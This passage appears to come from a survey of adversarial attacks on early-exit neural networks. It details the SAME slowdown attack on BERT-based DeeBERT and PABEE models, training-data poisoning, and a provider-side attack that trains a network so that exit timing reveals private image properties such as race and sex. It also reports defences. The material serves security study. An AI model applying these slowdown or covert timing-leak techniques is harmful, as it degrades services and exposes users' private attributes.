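The objective has two parts because the models use two exit rules. DeeBERT stops when entropy is low, so the first part pushes its exits' outputs towards the uniform distribution, as DeepSloth does. PABEE stops when several exits in a row agree, however low their confidence, so nearly uniform outputs could still make it stop if they all rank the same class first. The second part therefore gives neighbouring exits different target labels. If every exit currently predicts "positive" for a review, the targets alternate between "negative" and "positive". SAME also gives more weight to exits beyond the one where the model currently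 stops, because the input still has to pass them without triggering a stop.

Chen and colleagues report that SAME removes an average of 80% of the computational savings across eight language tasks. They measure savings as the speedup above 1. On film reviews, for example, DeeBERT's speedup fell from 2.40 to 1.10, a loss of 93% by this measure. The model used about 10.9 of its 12 layers on average, up from 5, so it lost 84% of the layers it had been saving. Accuracy fell from 89.9% to 63.5%. Adding a reward for wrong answers lowered accuracy to 24.1% with the same speedup.

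Models built on RoBERTa, which had more pre-training than BERT, resisted the attacks better than those built on BERT. On the same reviews, the RoBERTa version's speedup fell from 2.31 to 1.63 when the attack changed words and to 1.53 when it changed characters.

Attacks meant to change a model's predicted label had mixed effects on its speed. HotFlip raised a model's speedup from 2.09 to 6.48 on a duplicate-question task, while TextBugger lowered a PABEE model's speedup from 2.03 to 1.46 on a paraphrase task, removing more than half of the gain. *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (2023) also found that the direction of the effect depends on the task. TextFooler, another label attack, raised DeeBERT's efficacy from 0.36 to 0.40 on duplicate questions but lowered it from 0.34 to 0.20 on judging whether sentences are grammatical.

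Adversarial training partly restored the speedup lost under SAME. Chen and colleagues retrained four models whose average speedup had been 2.25 without an attack and 1.17 under SAME. The average under SAME rose to 1.58 after training on TextFooler examples and to 1.78 after training on SAME's own examples. They conclude that SAME's examples protect better, but the higher average comes from one model, whose speedup recovered to 3.20. TextFooler examples worked slightly better on the other three.

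### Recent slowdown attacks and the limit on the damage

Gu and colleagues survey slowdown attacks up to September 2026. Among recent attacks on multi-exit networks, SPLAT (2026) works without access to the network's internals, and others poison the training data so that the trained network rarely exits early. For language models, Gu and colleagues report that cleaning the input, for instance by passing it through a conversational model first, defends better than adversarial training.

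A slowdown attack can at most make a multi-exit classifier run all its layers and exits once. Attacks that make a language model generate endless text have no such limit unless the operator sets one. Gu and colleagues argue that whether a delay causes a failure depends on the whole system, including how much spare time it has and how it handles late answers. They recommend limiting the work that may enter a computationally heavy stage. For a multi-exit network, this would mean using the prediction from the deepest exit reached in time, even if its confidence is low, so the attack would reduce accuracy instead of causing a delay.

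### Exits that reveal private information

An attacker who supplies the network can control where images exit without altering the images. Tian and colleagues consider a cloud provider that can time each query but cannot see users' images or the network's answers, which secure hardware protects. The provider trains the network so that images with some private property, such as showing a white man, tend to leave at a chosen exit $T$. It can then infer the property when a query takes as long as exit $T$ does.

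Training adjusts the network's weights to control its confidence, using two terms at exit $T$. The first is selective label smoothing. Images with the property keep ordinary labels, which encourage high confidence. For other images, the true class gets a target probability of $1 - s$, and the other classes share $s$ equally. With ten classes and $s = 0.6$, the true class's target is 0.4, below the exit threshold of 0.9.

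The second term is the covariance between the output's entropy and the property,

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(H(p_T(x)),\, z\big)$$

where $H(p_T(x))$ is the entropy at exit $T$ and $z$ is 1 for images with the property and 0 for the others. Training lowers this covariance, so images with the property get low entropy and the others get high entropy. At the exits before $T$, the provider reverses the roles, so that images with the property are too uncertain to leave early. This step is essential. Without it, fewer than 1% of the images with the property left at exit $T$.

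Tian and colleagues tested ten properties on four image datasets. On average, 79% of the images that left at exit $T$ had the property, and 71% of the images with the property left there. The F1 score, which combines the two rates, averaged 0.73, compared with 0.25 for the best methods that only observe an unmodified network. The attack worked best on faces. For white men, who made up 14.5% of the images, the two rates were 96% and 79%. Fewer than half of the microscope images of breast tissue that left at exit $T$ had the property.

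Timing the network was almost as good as knowing the exit. On a graphics card, the times for consecutive exits differed by at least 0.26 milliseconds, and the provider could identify the correct exit more than 99% of the time.

Users would have little reason to suspect an attack. Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points, and speedup fell by less than 0.1 in eight of the ten tests. On the face images, accuracy rose by about two points. The manipulated networks were trained for 100 more epochs than the clean ones, which may explain part of that rise and may hide some of the losses the attack causes.

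Tian and colleagues tried two defences on one CIFAR-10 property. The first lets an image that passes the threshold exit only with some probability, so the exit reveals less. The second, which they only simulated, adds a random delay after the answer. Both lowered the attack's F1 score and the speedup. Making every answer take as long as the full network would hide the exit completely and still save computation, but users would no longer get faster answers. Tian and colleagues also suggest retraining the network on trusted data or inspecting its weights before use, but have tested neither.
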